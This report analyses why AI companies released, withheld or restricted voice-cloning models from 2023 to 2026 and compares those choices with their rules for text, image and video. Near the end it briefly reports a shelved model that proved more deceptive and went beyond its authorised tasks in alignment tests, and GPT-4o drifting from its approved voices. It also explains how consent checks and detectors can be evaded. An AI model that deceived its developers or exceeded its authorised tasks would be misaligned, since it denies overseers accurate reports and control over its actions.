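To clone a voice, the user starts the sequence with the codes of a three-second sample and its transcript. The model then continues in the same voice, much as a text generator continues a story in the style of its opening. It needs no speaker embedding or further training. When Wang and colleagues hid the sample from the first network, the clone's similarity to the speaker fell by more than half.

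The model also copies other features of the sample, such as an angry tone or the echo of a room. This could help a fraudster, because listeners could plausibly attribute the poor sound of a clone made from a poor recording to the recording conditions.

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours, mostly because they needed clean studio recordings with transcripts. The team accepted noisier recordings and transcribed them with speech-recognition software, despite its errors.

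Microsoft trained VALL-E on audiobooks from LibriLight, a collection assembled by Meta, according to AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*. In 2018, Google's private voice-search recordings had given it an advantage that outsiders couldn't easily match. Microsoft had no such advantage in 2023. It built VALL-E with a public codec, public recordings and 16 graphics processors, so any well-funded group could do the same after reading the paper.

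### Filling in missing speech

*Voicebox*, by Le, Vyas and colleagues, describes a model of the same name that fills gaps in recordings instead of continuing a sequence. To clone a voice, the user joins a short sample to a blank stretch and supplies the words for both. The model then fills the blank in a voice that matches the sample. It can also replace a single word in the middle of a real recording, as Adobe demonstrated with VoCo in 2016.

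Voicebox produces sound by flow matching, a method related to the diffusion used in DALL-E 2. During training, software mixes speech with random noise using the formula mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to estimate the direction from noise to speech, which is speech − noise. To generate audio, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the estimated direction.

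Because these training paths are straight lines, the model can take large steps and produce good speech in fewer than ten. At its fastest setting, Voicebox produced ten seconds of audio in about a third of a second, roughly 20 times faster than VALL-E, though with some loss of quality. That was fast enough for a phone conversation, unlike Tortoise, the free cloning program from 2022.

Le and colleagues trained one version on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours in six languages. The table compares the English version with VALL-E and with YourTTS, a cloning model whose weights were already public. All three models imitated each speaker from a three-second sample. Software scored how closely each imitation matched the speaker's voice, from −1 to 1, and transcription software measured how many words came out wrong.

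| Speech | Similarity to the speaker | Word errors | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.754 | 2.2% | |
| YourTTS | 0.337 | 7.7% | The weights |
| VALL-E | 0.580 | 5.9% | A paper and samples |
| Voicebox | 0.681 | 1.9% | A paper and samples |

VALL-E therefore had a large advantage over public tools in early 2023. Human ratings partly matched the software's results. On audiobook recordings, listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the speaker at 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for real speech and 3.45 for YourTTS. In a second test, with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real speech 4.29. Wang and colleagues attributed the weaker result to their training data, which contained few strong accents. Only six people gave the similarity ratings in these tests, so small differences mean little. VALL-E also sometimes skipped or repeated words.

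In another Meta experiment, Le and colleagues trained a smaller Voicebox on four amounts of speech. Similarity to the imitated voice rose from 0.151 with 60 hours to 0.417 with 600, 0.573 with 6,000 and 0.645 with 60,000, while word errors fell only from 2.3 to 2.05 per cent. The extra recordings, which also contained more speakers, improved the model's imitation of voices much more than its pronunciation. A developer that wanted clear synthetic speech without good cloning could have stopped at 60 hours.

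### Misuse warnings and Meta's detector

Wang and colleagues warned in the last paragraph before the references that VALL-E might carry risks "such as spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". They wrote that it would be possible to build a detector for its output, but did not report building one. On the project's web page, Microsoft added that the experiments assumed the speaker had agreed to the cloning, and that any real-world version should include a way to confirm that agreement.

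Microsoft's statements about VALL-E are risk notices, because the company did not give misuse as its reason for keeping the model. It took the same approach to the model's successor. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported speech as good as a human's on two standard tests, and Microsoft said it had no plans to put the model into a product or widen access. The company already sold a voice-cloning service with consent checks, so it had a commercial reason not to give away a better one.

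Meta gave misuse as its reason for withholding Voicebox. It also cited a "highly effective classifier" for telling Voicebox's output from real speech.

The results for this detector are less reassuring than the description. It distinguished Voicebox's output from ordinary recordings every time, but Le and colleagues suspected that it was recognising traces of the vocoder, the component that turns the model's output into a sound wave. They therefore passed real recordings through the same vocoder and repeated the test. Accuracy fell to 91 per cent when Voicebox had generated nine-tenths of the clip and to 70 per cent when it had generated three-tenths, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

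The perfect score therefore depended on a component that a forger could replace. The detector was also weakest on lightly edited recordings, although Le and colleagues thought it would improve with a better way of combining its results for parts of a clip. They planned to explore building a hidden fingerprint into the speech instead. Meta withheld the model despite having the detector, which suggests it did not think detection was enough protection.

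News coverage made Meta's statement sound stronger than it was. TechRadar's headline, *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*, used words that do not appear in Meta's announcement, and the article suggested that such technology "could quite literally start a war". The Stack gave the more ordinary example of a criminal copying a chief executive's voice to persuade an employee to help with a fraud.

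### ElevenLabs' launch and the abuse that followed

Meta made this decision after the public had seen how people used an easy voice-cloning service. ElevenLabs opened its service on 23 January 2023. Anyone could create a free account, upload about a minute of someone's speech and type words for the clone to read.

Within days, users of the message board 4chan had made clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent text. The technology site Motherboard reported that in one clip, a copy of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and asked the public for suggestions. It considered checking users' identities and reviewing every cloning request by hand. It then restricted cloning to paid plans, which started at $5 a month, because free, anonymous accounts had produced nearly all the malicious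 clips.

The company released a capability with few limits, people abused it, and the company tightened access within about a week. This sequence fits the recorded-misuse explanation better than any earlier decision about voice models. But the new rule, which required a card payment, was much weaker than Microsoft's requirement of a recorded statement from the speaker, because a payment helps to identify an abuser afterwards but does not show that the speaker agreed.

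In June 2023 ElevenLabs also published a tool for checking whether a clip came from its service. In early 2024, after a robocall imitated President Biden, it began blocking voice clones of candidates in the American and British elections.

ElevenLabs had less freedom to withhold voice cloning than its larger competitors. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI could do without revenue from cloning, but it was one of ElevenLabs' main products. Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski* attributes the company's survival to a relentless focus on audio while others built general-purpose models. All four companies knew about much the same danger, and the one that depended on voice sold cloning most freely, which supports the commercial explanation.

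The abuse also complicates the case for withholding Voicebox, because by June 2023 anyone with $5 and a minute of audio could already make a convincing clone. Gizmodo's article on Voicebox mentioned both harmless and abusive uses of such tools. Voicebox needed only about two seconds of audio, which made it easier to clone people with few recordings online but made much less difference for celebrities or anyone who posts videos. Meta also could not have recalled the weights once it released them.

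### Meta's decisions on text, speech and images

Meta released or announced several other models around the same time, and its decisions on those can also be compared with its decisions on Voicebox and Llama 2.

| Model | Date | What it produced | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Text | Weights, for approved researchers |
| Massively Multilingual Speech | May 2023 | Speech in over 1,000 languages, without cloning | Weights, for non-commercial use |
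| Voicebox | June 2023 | Speech, with cloning | A paper and samples |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Text | Weights, for research and business |
| Audiobox | December 2023 | Speech and other sounds, with cloning | A web demo |
| Chameleon | June 2024 | Text and images | Weights, for research, with text output only |

Meta also cited misuse when it limited access to LLaMA in February 2023. It chose a non-commercial licence and approved users one by one "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". In June it gave essentially the same reason for withholding Voicebox, but this time it did not let outside researchers apply for the weights, perhaps because LLaMA had leaked in March.

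The leak may have made Meta more cautious about Voicebox, but it had the opposite effect on Meta's text models. Adgully's *Meta, Microsoft unveil next-gen open source large language model Llama* reported that LLaMA had attracted over 100,000 requests for access. For Llama 2, Meta dropped case-by-case approval and relied on a licence with rules on acceptable use. Meta wrote that an open approach was right for today's AI models, "especially those in the generative space". It had withheld Voicebox, also a generative model, 32 days earlier.

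Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release of Llama 2 by calling current models "quite stupid", according to BeInCrypto. His argument addresses the fear that an AI system will escape human control, but not the fear that criminals will use one. It would also apply even more strongly to Voicebox, the voice-cloning model that Meta withheld, since Voicebox can only read out the words it receives.

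Meta thought text models could be harmful too. It released three sizes of Llama 2 on the same day but delayed a fourth, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had time to test that version thoroughly for dangerous output. The released versions included models both larger and smaller than the delayed one.

Massively Multilingual Speech is the most useful comparison with Voicebox. Meta wrote in May 2023 that the project expanded speech technology from about 100 languages to more than 1,000. It included text-to-speech models that anyone could download, but these spoke each language in a fixed voice and could not copy a new speaker from a recording. Meta withheld Voicebox less than a month after releasing them. The two decisions are consistent with a wish to protect people's likenesses, but not with a fear of synthetic speech in general.

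Other explanations remain possible. A lab that cared mainly about how easily others could copy its models would also have withheld Voicebox and released Llama 2. Voicebox was far ahead of the public cloning models, but when Llama 2 came out, people could already download Falcon, a text generator from Abu Dhabi, and the leaked LLaMA. Size also mattered, because Voicebox's main network has 330 million weights, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama 2, and would have run on an ordinary computer.

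Meta let the public clone their own voices in a web demo of Audiobox, Voicebox's successor. Users had to read out a sentence that changed at short intervals, which made it hard to submit a recording of somebody else. Meta also barred residents of Illinois and Texas, which have laws on collecting biometric data such as voiceprints. A cloned voice is no more dangerous in those states than elsewhere, so legal liability must have shaped this part of the decision. However, those laws concern the collection of people's voices, so they do not explain why Meta withheld the model's weights.

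In October 2024, a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University published F5-TTS and its weights. Like Voicebox, F5-TTS fills in hidden speech by flow matching. Withholding Voicebox had delayed a free equivalent by at most about 16 months.

#### Chameleon without pictures

Meta was cautious about images as well as voices. Its Chameleon model turns text and images into codes from one shared list, so a single network can read and produce either. In June 2024 Meta released "key components" of Chameleon under a research-only licence, according to the company's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024). The released versions accepted text and images but produced only text. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this limit as a safety measure.

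Meta made opposite decisions about two outputs of the same model, so this case avoids most of the differences that complicate comparing Voicebox with Llama 2. Commercial value doesn't obviously explain the decision to withhold image generation, because Stable Diffusion and other good image generators had been free for almost two years. Their availability also meant that withholding another one prevented little harm. Meta may have been protecting its reputation, as Google probably was with Imagen.

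The restriction lasted about three weeks. In July, researchers published Anole, a version of Chameleon that could generate images again after they retrained a small part of the network on roughly 6,000 images. Meta's published weights still contained most of what the model had learned about images, so removing image output had only hidden the ability.

On the day it released Chameleon, Meta also released a text-to-music model and a technique for detecting AI-generated speech. It was evidently willing to publish audio models that did not copy anyone's voice.

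### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, around the time Microsoft was finishing VALL-E, but did not announce it until March 2024. The model uses a 15-second recording of a person's speech to read a text in that person's voice. It generates the speech by diffusion, as DALL-E 2 does with images, without fine-tuning for each new speaker.

The company revealed the technology to different groups at different times, as it explained in OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024):

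| Date | Who got access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2023 | Senior policymakers | Watch demonstrations |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users | Talk to ChatGPT in preset voices |
| November 2023 | Developers, through an API | Turn text into speech in six preset voices |
| Late 2023 | A small group of partners | Create custom voices |
| March 2024 | The public | Hear samples and read about the model |

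The preset voices in OpenAI's API were also clones. OpenAI hired professional actors, recorded 15 seconds of each and gave the recordings to Voice Engine. Developers who bought this speech were using the same model as the partners who could create custom voices, except that OpenAI had chosen the recordings.

OpenAI's decision is the best evidence in this period for the likeness explanation. Unlike Google in 2018, OpenAI had a single finished model, and it sold the speech while withholding the ability to choose the speaker. If OpenAI had feared synthetic speech itself, it would have restricted the speech too.

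Preset voices gave some reason to worry too. *AI Voice Tools Enter a New Era of Risk*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, cites research that people find a source more intelligent and credible when they hear it than when they read it. That effect does not depend on copying anyone's voice. Sony AI's *Not My Voice* identifies five patterns in recorded incidents with speech generators: clones of voice actors, consumer fraud, imitations of the dead, fake audio of politicians, and swatting, in which a caller invents an emergency to send armed police to someone's home. A swatter can use any voice that sounds human. OpenAI still sold preset voices to developers in general, so it evidently worried much more about impersonation.

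#### The March 2024 preview

OpenAI announced on 29 March 2024 that it would "preview but not widely release" Voice Engine. It wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, "which are especially top of mind in an election year". This was hazard framing, because OpenAI gave possible misuse as its reason for being cautious about a broader release.

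The partners included a company that translated videos in the speaker's own voice and another that made communication devices for people who could not speak. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital system used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Their only sample was a video she had recorded for a school project. Many patients never made a long recording while they could, so a model that needs only a short sample is valuable as well as dangerous.

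The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build products in which individual users created their own voices. OpenAI added a watermark to the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI proposed two further safeguards for any wide release of a voice model, by itself or another company. Software should verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" should block voices too similar to those of prominent people, such as politicians and celebrities. The speaker check would also protect people not prominent enough for the list. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers, and called for public education and better ways to trace the origin of recordings.

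Lyrebird had argued in 2017 that the public needed access to voice cloning to become sceptical of recordings. OpenAI tried to warn people without giving them the tool. This avoided the main weakness of Lyrebird's plan, but other companies were already selling voice cloning, and OpenAI's restraint did not stop them. Schaake argued in *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear* that independent assessments should apply equally to companies that wanted to be careful and those that wanted to race ahead.

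The election may have strengthened OpenAI's caution but cannot have caused all of it. OpenAI was already withholding cloning from the public throughout 2023, when it was selling the preset voices, and it still had not released Voice Engine widely at the end of 2024, after the election. The remark about the election still seems to support the media salience explanation. The Biden robocall in January 2024 had drawn attention to cloned voices, and GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* discussed the two together.

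OpenAI had apparently come close to a larger launch. TechCrunch later reported that a draft announcement, dated 7 March 2024, would have given up to 100 trusted developers access to the model, with a wider release to follow. The company had also set prices. It postponed the announcement shortly before that date and published the more cautious one three weeks later. The robocall had happened six weeks before 7 March, so OpenAI had planned to sell voice cloning in an election year knowing about the incident. What changed in those three weeks is not publicly known. OpenAI later offered custom voices to some customers.

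OpenAI kept the weights of its text generator GPT-4 and sold access to it, so it was not generally more open with text than with voice. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted Llama 2 with OpenAI's retreat from publishing its models. OpenAI's text and voice models differed in what paying customers could do with them, since customers could ask GPT-4 to write in almost any style but could not ask Voice Engine to speak in whatever voice they chose.

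### GPT-4o and preset voices

In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces text and sound directly. This made the restriction to preset voices harder to enforce. OpenAI controlled which recordings went into Voice Engine, but GPT-4o receives the user's voice as input throughout a spoken conversation and could in principle answer in that voice.

In testing, GPT-4o occasionally departed from its approved voices, OpenAI reported in August 2024 in the model's system card, a document on its risks. To prevent this, the company trained the model to keep to those voices and added a second program that checked the audio output and stopped the conversation if the voice changed. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI thus restricted customers' use of the model's ability to imitate voices, but it did not impose a similar rule on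 writing style.

OpenAI chose the voices itself, but many listeners thought one of them, Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined an offer to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew Sky in May after her lawyers demanded an explanation. The company said another actress had recorded the voice and that it had not meant to imitate Johansson. In June it described its casting process and confirmed that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices when it was released generally.

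The dispute partly supports the liability explanation, because a complaint from one famous person had an immediate effect without any reported fraud. But OpenAI had limited the public to preset voices since September 2023, so the complaint did not cause that restriction.

### Stability AI and speech

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, has called voice the most dangerous modality. OpenAI and Meta had described particular voice models as risky but had not ranked voice above text and images. Mostaque's opinion has some credibility because he did not seem to want every model kept closed. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights despite knowing the risks.

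Stability AI handled speech differently from pictures, sharing samples from a text-to-speech model but not its weights. *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (Lyth and King, 2024) describes the model, which came from the company and the University of Edinburgh. It lets users specify features of a voice in words, such as its pitch, pace and recording quality. Lyth and King trained it on amateur audiobook recordings and a small amount of clean speech.

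This model did not need a recording of anyone, so it was poorly suited to copying a particular person's voice. If Stability AI withheld it because of danger, the company was worried about more than the copying of individual voices, which would support the broader modality explanation. But Stability AI was short of money in early 2024 and may just have hoped to sell the technology. In April, about two months after the paper appeared, Hugging Face published Parler-TTS, an open model based on it.

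## Restrictions and releases in 2025 and 2026

By October 2026, a business that wanted OpenAI to copy a voice had to apply through the company's sales team and submit a recording of the speaker agreeing to it. Anyone with a suitable computer could avoid these requirements by downloading Qwen3-TTS, a free model that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Microsoft and the French company Mistral published speech models but left out the component needed to copy a new voice.

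In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI relaxed its rules on pictures of real people but required consent for realistic videos of them. Labs that held back text models were now worried about hacking, biological weapons and the behaviour of the models themselves, rather than fake news as in 2019.

### Cloning as a paid service

OpenAI expanded access to voice cloning slowly. In March 2025, a year after previewing Voice Engine, it released a speech model that let developers control the speaking style, but only in preset voices. It planned to allow custom voices later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles*. In December 2025 it gave more customers access to cloning but still required them to be "eligible", a limit meant "to ensure safe use", according to Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025). In September 2026 customers still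 had to ask the sales team about eligibility, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

OpenAI mentioned the 2024 election when it previewed Voice Engine, and it widened access a year after the election, as the media salience explanation predicts. But it kept vetting customers, so the election can explain only part of its caution.

An approved customer submits two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the voices don't match, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way, according to OpenAI's guide for developers.

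Any API customer can instead describe an invented voice in words, including its accent, pitch and raspiness, and use it with GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's conversational voice model. This requires no recording or consent. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or a fictional character. The company now lets customers design invented voices but still controls copies of real ones. This strengthens the likeness explanation over the alternative, plausible in 2024, that OpenAI wanted to choose every voice itself.

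xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets ordinary customers clone a voice from about a minute of speech. The speaker reads a passphrase aloud while software checks it, and the software then compares that voice with the one in the sample. xAI says this makes it impossible to clone somebody else, according to an article on the launch in The Decoder. Customers can make up to 30 voices for free on xAI's website. Businesses with an Enterprise contract can also create voices through the API, where the only required input is an audio file, according to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide for developers. xAI does not mention a consent check for this second route, so it may be relying on the contract.

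xAI offers cloning only in the United States, and not in Illinois. Meta had excluded Illinois and Texas from its Audiobox demo. Illinois law lets individuals sue companies that collect their voiceprints without permission, whereas in Texas only the state's attorney general can enforce the equivalent law. Fear of lawsuits is therefore the likeliest reason for the Illinois rule. The consent check may even add to the legal risk, because comparing two voices can involve making voiceprints.

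A forger could try to fool either company's check with a voice clone made elsewhere. OpenAI's sentence never changes, so the forger could prepare a fake reading of it in advance. xAI's passphrase is harder to fake because the speaker must read it live. But a forger who already has a convincing clone has little reason to fool a check to get another, so the checks mainly stop people who have no other cloning tool.

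In 2025, Google began selling voice cloning from about ten seconds of speech. Like OpenAI, it approved customers individually and required a recorded statement of consent. ElevenLabs, which had moved cloning to paid plans after the abuse of 2023, asked users making quick clones only to confirm that they had the right to copy the voice. For higher-quality clones made from longer recordings, it required the speaker to read a text aloud as proof of identity.

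### Free models that clone

The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, according to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That is over 80 times as much speech as Microsoft used for VALL-E. The model comes in two sizes, with 600 million and 1.7 billion weights, and both are small enough to run on a personal computer.

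Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice in two ways. One method reduces a recording to a speaker embedding, as Google's 2018 system did, and is quick enough for live conversation. The other continues from the recording and its transcript, as VALL-E did, and better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. In Alibaba's own tests, which used software to measure similarity, the clones were closer to the original speaker than ElevenLabs' in all ten languages. In English, the versions of Qwen3-TTS scored between 0.775 and 0.829, against 0.613 for ElevenLabs.

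Alibaba released the models under a licence that permits commercial use, and Hu and colleagues do not discuss misuse. They had also built versions limited to preset voices or voices described in words. Alibaba could have released only those and withheld the cloning versions, but it released both. Protecting people's likenesses evidently did not determine this decision.

The table compares Qwen3-TTS with three services whose developers keep the cloning software on their own servers.

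| Developer | Who can clone a voice | Speech needed | Evidence that the speaker agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved customers | Up to 60 seconds | A recorded sentence in a matching voice |
| xAI | Customers in the United States, except Illinois | About a minute | A live passphrase in a matching voice |
| Mistral | Customers of its online service | Three seconds | The customer's promise, under the terms of use |
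| Alibaba | Anyone who downloads Qwen3-TTS | Three seconds | None |

In 2025 the voice company Resemble AI published Chatterbox, another free model that clones a voice from a short recording. Its software adds an inaudible watermark to the speech, but people who run the code on their own computers can remove that step.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with Chatterbox and two older free models, including F5-TTS, which works much like Meta's Voicebox. The tests covered read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air traffic control. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in the results as the choice of model did. Qwen3-TTS was the most intelligible but did worse on rhythm and melody. If the free models perform this similarly, withholding any one of them would achieve little. Automated measures also ranked the models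 differently than human listeners did, which is a reason for caution about Alibaba's similarity scores.

Open weights still let a forger alter a model to evade some detectors, which a paid service does not. Simon King, a speech researcher at the University of Edinburgh, observes that practically all corporations now let customers build custom voices with little or no skill. King (2026) argues in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that detectors can readily catch fakes from such services because the models are already known. But someone with a model's code and weights can make almost trivial changes that cause some detectors to fail. King thinks a typical computer science undergraduate could make these changes. Building a new model takes more expertise and a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

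King applies this to Voicebox. Meta had a detector for Voicebox's speech, but if it had also released the code, people could have changed the model enough to evade the detector. This is a better reason to withhold a model than the existence of voice cloning alone, but it was already weak by 2025 because forgers had plenty of other open code to start from.

### VibeVoice's release and partial withdrawal

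In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers, for anyone to download. Its cloud business had for years sold voice cloning, much the same ability, only to approved customers who could supply a recording of the speaker's consent. The most natural explanation for the difference is that Microsoft's researchers and its cloud business had different habits, which fits the idea that release decisions depend on staff and culture.

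On 4 September Microsoft deleted a larger version of the model, with about 7 billion weights, and took down the code. The next day it reopened the project's page without the code, according to a notice on PyPI (2025), a site where programmers share software. Microsoft did not describe the misuse that prompted the removal.

Microsoft first said the project would stay disabled until it was confident that such use was no longer possible, according to a saved copy of its page. It could never have met this condition, because people had already downloaded the model. It later reworded the statement to say only that it had removed the code.

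The withdrawal had little practical effect. The programmer who posted the notice on PyPI had saved the code and models about two days before the code disappeared. Other users reposted the larger model on Hugging Face with Microsoft's original list of prohibited uses. Microsoft never took down the smaller model, and its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page was still online in August 2026.

#### How Microsoft's warnings changed

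Microsoft's warnings about voice cloning grew broader after 2023 and put more of the responsibility on users. With VALL-E, Wang and colleagues had worried mainly about impersonation, and Microsoft had proposed a detector and a consent check, both of which the developer would build. *VALL-E 2* called for both again a year later.

Microsoft's *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) warned of "impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation" and recommended the model only for research. On the project's page, Microsoft told users to obey the law, check that their content was accurate and avoid misleading people. It recommended disclosing the use of AI, but no longer proposed that the developer verify the speaker's approval.

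Microsoft's warnings thus did not match its release decisions. It gave its broadest warning about a model it published, and a milder one about VALL-E, which it did not release.

#### VibeVoice-Realtime

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, published in December 2025. The model has 500 million weights and starts producing speech within about 300 milliseconds. Before release, Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer, the component that converts a recording into numbers the model can use, so users could choose among voices Microsoft had already converted but could not add their own. Anyone who needed another voice had to contact the company. Microsoft also built in an audible statement that AI had generated the speech.

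Microsoft said it had removed the component to reduce the risk of misuse, which is hazard framing. It said supplying the voices in this form also made the model respond faster. Microsoft published a model that could clone voices, discovered abuse, and then left cloning out of the next model, which is strong evidence for the recorded-misuse explanation.

### Voxtral without its encoder

Mistral did something very similar in March 2026 with Voxtral TTS, which has about 4 billion weights. In the full system, an encoder divides a recording into 12.5 slices per second and converts each slice into 37 codes. One code in each slice mainly represents what the person is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. A three-second sample becomes about 1,400 codes, which the model uses to read the user's text in the same voice.

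In *Voxtral TTS*, Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of nine languages to compare Voxtral's voice clones with those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. The listeners preferred Voxtral's 68.4 per cent of the time overall, from 49.4 per cent in Dutch to 87.8 per cent in Spanish. Liu and colleagues write that they are releasing the model's weights, and they do not discuss misuse.

But the public weights don't include the encoder. Anyone who supplies a recording to clone gets an error message, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model. The free version comes with 20 preset voices. For other voices, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* page directs people to the company's online platform. Under the terms in Mistral's *Voices*, customers there agree not to impersonate anyone or clone a voice without explicit consent.

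Mistral does not appear to have explained why it left out the encoder. In its announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), it promoted easy adaptation to new voices and described the free version only as having "several reference voices". Money is at least as plausible a motive as safety. Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters and does not allow commercial use of the free version, although it allowed commercial use of its earlier Voxtral models, as Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported. Mistral attributes the stricter licence to the recordings behind the preset voices. A company mainly worried about impersonation would probably have said so, and would have had reason to ask its paying customers for more than a promise.

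Microsoft and Mistral both withheld an encoder, but only Microsoft cited a danger. It is unclear how long withholding the encoder will protect anyone. The published part of Mistral's Voxtral turns codes into sound, so someone could in principle train a new encoder by testing whether the sound produced from its codes matches the original recording. Outside researchers had earlier restored the missing image output of Meta's Chameleon in about three weeks.

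### OpenAI's rules on real people in images and video

DALL-E 3, the image generator OpenAI released in 2023, refused to make pictures of public figures requested by name. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o that let users make pictures of adult public figures unless the person had asked OpenAI to block such pictures (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). OpenAI kept stricter rules for pictures of children.

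Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company wanted to replace blanket refusals with rules aimed at preventing real harm, and did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. Jang argued from fairness and creative freedom, and did not claim that fake pictures of politicians had become rarer or less harmful. The marginal risk had fallen, because people had been able to make such pictures with free software since 2022.

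Six months later, OpenAI chose the opposite default for Sora 2, which makes videos with sound. At launch in September 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures and did not let users upload pictures of realistic people. It made an exception for people who opted in through a feature called cameo. They recorded their face and voice, which also verified their identity, and chose who could use their likeness. They could later withdraw permission. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent among the model's new risks.

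OpenAI had not protected the likenesses of dead people. In October 2025, after users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the company blocked his likeness at his estate's request. It said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask for the same. It also strengthened its safeguards after users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI made both changes in response to recorded misuse and to complaints from people with some legal standing.

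OpenAI therefore allowed still pictures of a famous person unless that person opted out, but allowed videos only if the person opted in. OpenAI set both rules in the same year, so the likeness explanation cannot account for the difference by itself. OpenAI may have thought that a moving, speaking fake would be more convincing. It may also have had more to lose from an abusive video, because people had fewer good substitutes for Sora 2 than for a picture generator. xAI's rules also varied by medium. It verified speakers before cloning their voices, while people used its Grok image generator to make sexual pictures of real people.

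### New dangers from text models

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because it was concerned that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers it tests for under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that determines which safeguards a new model needs before release. It chose to handle propaganda through its usage rules and by investigating people who broke them. The remaining dangers were biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development.

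The following month Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model to the public with filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. It added these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

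OpenAI studied similar dangers before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open text generators since GPT-2. Because anyone can retrain an open model, the company's researchers imitated a malicious user by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the result was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could do in biology. This was a much more direct test of marginal risk than OpenAI had made for GPT-2. After the release, people still needed OpenAI's approval to clone a voice with its technology.

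In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a text model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could repair their products before others had comparable tools.

Anthropic had stronger reasons for restricting its model than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's model had found real software flaws, while OpenAI had mostly listed abuses it could imagine. Giving defenders a head start was also more useful, because programmers can repair a software flaw once they know about it, unlike the public's vulnerability to fake text.

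OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This danger does not require a malicious user, so no record of misuse could have revealed it. Text generators now also write commands that computers carry out, so a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage before anyone reads its output.

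## What is known about voice-clone fraud

Criminals have used imitation voices to steal millions of dollars from companies and wealthy people, but investigators have rarely identified the software. Often they have not shown that software produced the voice, because a human mimic can also sound like a victim's boss and few victims record their calls. The FBI first counted fraud involving AI in 2025. Most of the money was lost to investment scams, and very little to callers posing as a relative in trouble.

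### Documented cases

| Case | Loss | How the impostor made contact | Evidence that the voice was synthetic | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, March 2019 | €220,000 | Phone | An insurer's account | Not named |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | None | Recorded phone message | The organiser's admission and emails | ElevenLabs |
| Arup, January 2024 | HK$200 million | Email, video meeting and text messages | Confirmation by the company and police | Unknown |
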